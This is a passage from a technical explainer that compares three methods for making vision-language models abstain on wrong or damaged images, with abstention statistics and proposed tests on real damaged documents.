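ReFrain did worse than CLIP-UP when the image was wrong. On the main test set, it abstained correctly on 68.36% of these questions, compared with 76.83% for CLIP-UP. On the science diagrams, the rates were 33.72% and 42.44%. ReFrain's advantage came on questions with missing or unrelated answer options, which a system can often detect from the text alone, as He and Chen's classifier showed on the same benchmark. Its overall score is therefore weak evidence that it bases abstention on the image.

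### Choosing between the methods

| | KIE-HVQA training | TIDE | ReFrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Damaged documents with labels for individual characters | Questions with correct, blank and wrong images | Answerable and unanswerable questions, plus answerable ones for the threshold |
| Access needed | The model's weights | The model's weights | Scores for all possible first tokens |
| Effect on answerable questions | Ordinary reading scores almost unchanged | 3.5 to 25.0% declined across four Qwen runs | 8 right answers lost out of 5,626 questions |
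| New kinds of damage | Not tested separately | Declines more often on blurred or covered images | No test with damaged images |

The figures for answerable questions aren't directly comparable, because Zhang counted lost and corrected answers separately and Ahmed and colleagues didn't. A TIDE model may decline a question that it would have got wrong anyway, and its training also corrects some answers. In the four Qwen runs, accuracy on valid images was 47.0% before training and between 45.7% and 52.6% afterward.

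KIE-HVQA's character labels take the most work to make by hand, but software can produce them if it also adds the damage to the images. TIDE's wrong images are easy to get because they can come from other questions in the dataset. Choosing them at random worked about as well as choosing them carefully, with mirage rates of 5.8% and 6.1% respectively.

None of these methods is available to a developer who can only send requests to a proprietary model. Even ReFrain needs a score for every token in the vocabulary. Such a developer could use a separate program to check whether the image matches the question, which Ahmed and colleagues also tested. On one Qwen model, a filter based on the image-matching model SigLIP reached the same 6.0% mirage rate as TIDE with slightly fewer false abstentions. But the filtered model answered only 38.4% of the valid questions correctly, compared with 45.4% for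 TIDE, because a filter can discard answers but can't improve them.

### What each method would do with the smudged digit

KIE-HVQA training fits the smudged cell best. If the smudge hides the digit completely, the trained model should leave a space for it and write "2,7 4". If traces make the digit recognisable, the model should write it and list it as damaged. But a space inside a number is risky, because a program that removes spaces would turn "2,7 4" into "2,74" and might store it as 274, about a tenth of the true value. A developer should use a visible mark instead and have the assistant explain it.

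TIDE would probably not help much with the smudge. Its training treats a whole image as either valid or invalid, and the sales report is the right page for the question. The model may therefore answer 2,784 as before. If it declines, it is trained to say that the image doesn't show what the question asks about, so the user doesn't learn the three legible digits.

ReFrain would need a new fallback reply, because a question about South's revenue has no "none of the above" option. It may also check too early, because its probe uses the scores for the first token of the answer. If the model writes one digit at a time, that token is the clearly printed 2. Munim and colleagues found that the first token's probability was close to useless for spotting errors in handwritten records. ReFrain's probe uses far more information than that, so it might do better, but Zhang didn't test it on numbers. A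 developer could train a similar probe on every digit and replace only the doubtful one.

### Tests for learning only artificial damage

A model trained on artificial damage may learn to recognise the marks left by the editing software instead of judging whether it can read a character. It might leave a gap wherever it sees a neat grey rectangle, but guess when a coffee stain or a fold hides a digit.

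A developer could detect this by holding back some kinds of damage during training, for example by training on blur and rectangles, then testing on glare, stains and faded ink. *Semantic Flip* did something similar with questions, leaving two categories of unanswerable question out of the training data for one of its methods. He and colleagues report no such test for damage, and their test images have the same kinds of simulated damage as their training images. *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* (2026) has since reused KIE-HVQA to evaluate another method, so that evaluation has the same limit.

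TIDE comes closest to passing a test of this kind, because its training included no blurred or partly covered images. Ahmed and colleagues blurred valid images or covered their centres, then asked the original questions again. The figures below are for one Qwen run with a high rate of false abstention. The "wrong" share is calculated by subtracting the other two shares from 100%.

| Image | Original model: declined / right / wrong | TIDE: declined / right / wrong |
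|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 10% / 45% / 45% | 29% / 44% / 27% |
| Strongest blur | 27% / 23% / 49% | 63% / 17% / 20% |
| 75% covered | 26% / 26% / 48% | 67% / 17% / 15% |

The TIDE model abstained more often as the damage increased, and its share of wrong answers fell, while the original model's rose slightly. But it also gave fewer right answers than the original model on the damaged images, so some of its abstentions must have been false. Nobody labelled which damaged images were still readable, so the results don't show how many abstentions were false.

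Degrading an image in finer steps would show more clearly where a model starts to abstain. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026) adds noise or blur to medical images in 14 steps, ending with a black image, and counts right answers, other answers and abstentions at each step. When reading a scanned number, a good model should switch from answering to abstaining at about the point where people can no longer read the digits. A model that abstains as soon as it detects any blur would switch too early.

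A developer can also place the damage where it hides no text. If the smudge covers only the blank margin beside South's cell, the model should still read 2,754. If the model leaves out a digit, it is reacting to the smudge rather than to missing evidence. KIE-HVQA partly tests this with characters that are damaged but still recognisable, though these are also artificial.

The most important test of abstention is on images with real damage, and none of the three papers reports one. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* shows why such a test matters for reading. It tests 58 models on the same 1,475 pages as clean images, with simulated damage, and after real capture or sharing, such as photographing a printout. The average score fell by 3.34 points with simulated damage and by 11.61 with real damage. The real damage may simply have been stronger, but a developer who tested only the simulated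 pages would have expected a much smaller drop. In *When Harness Beats Scale, and When Reading Beats Both*, a system scored 85.3% on clean validation documents but 13.58% on low-resolution test scans with watermarks.

These benchmarks measure how well a model reads, so a developer would have to add labels showing which characters are legible. The Uruguayan archive studied by Gardella and colleagues would be a good source of naturally damaged pages. Two people could mark each character in a sample as clear, doubtful or unreadable without seeing the model's output. The developer could then measure how often the model makes up a reading for an unreadable character and how often it leaves out a clear one, and compare both rates with the model's rates on pages with simulated damage.
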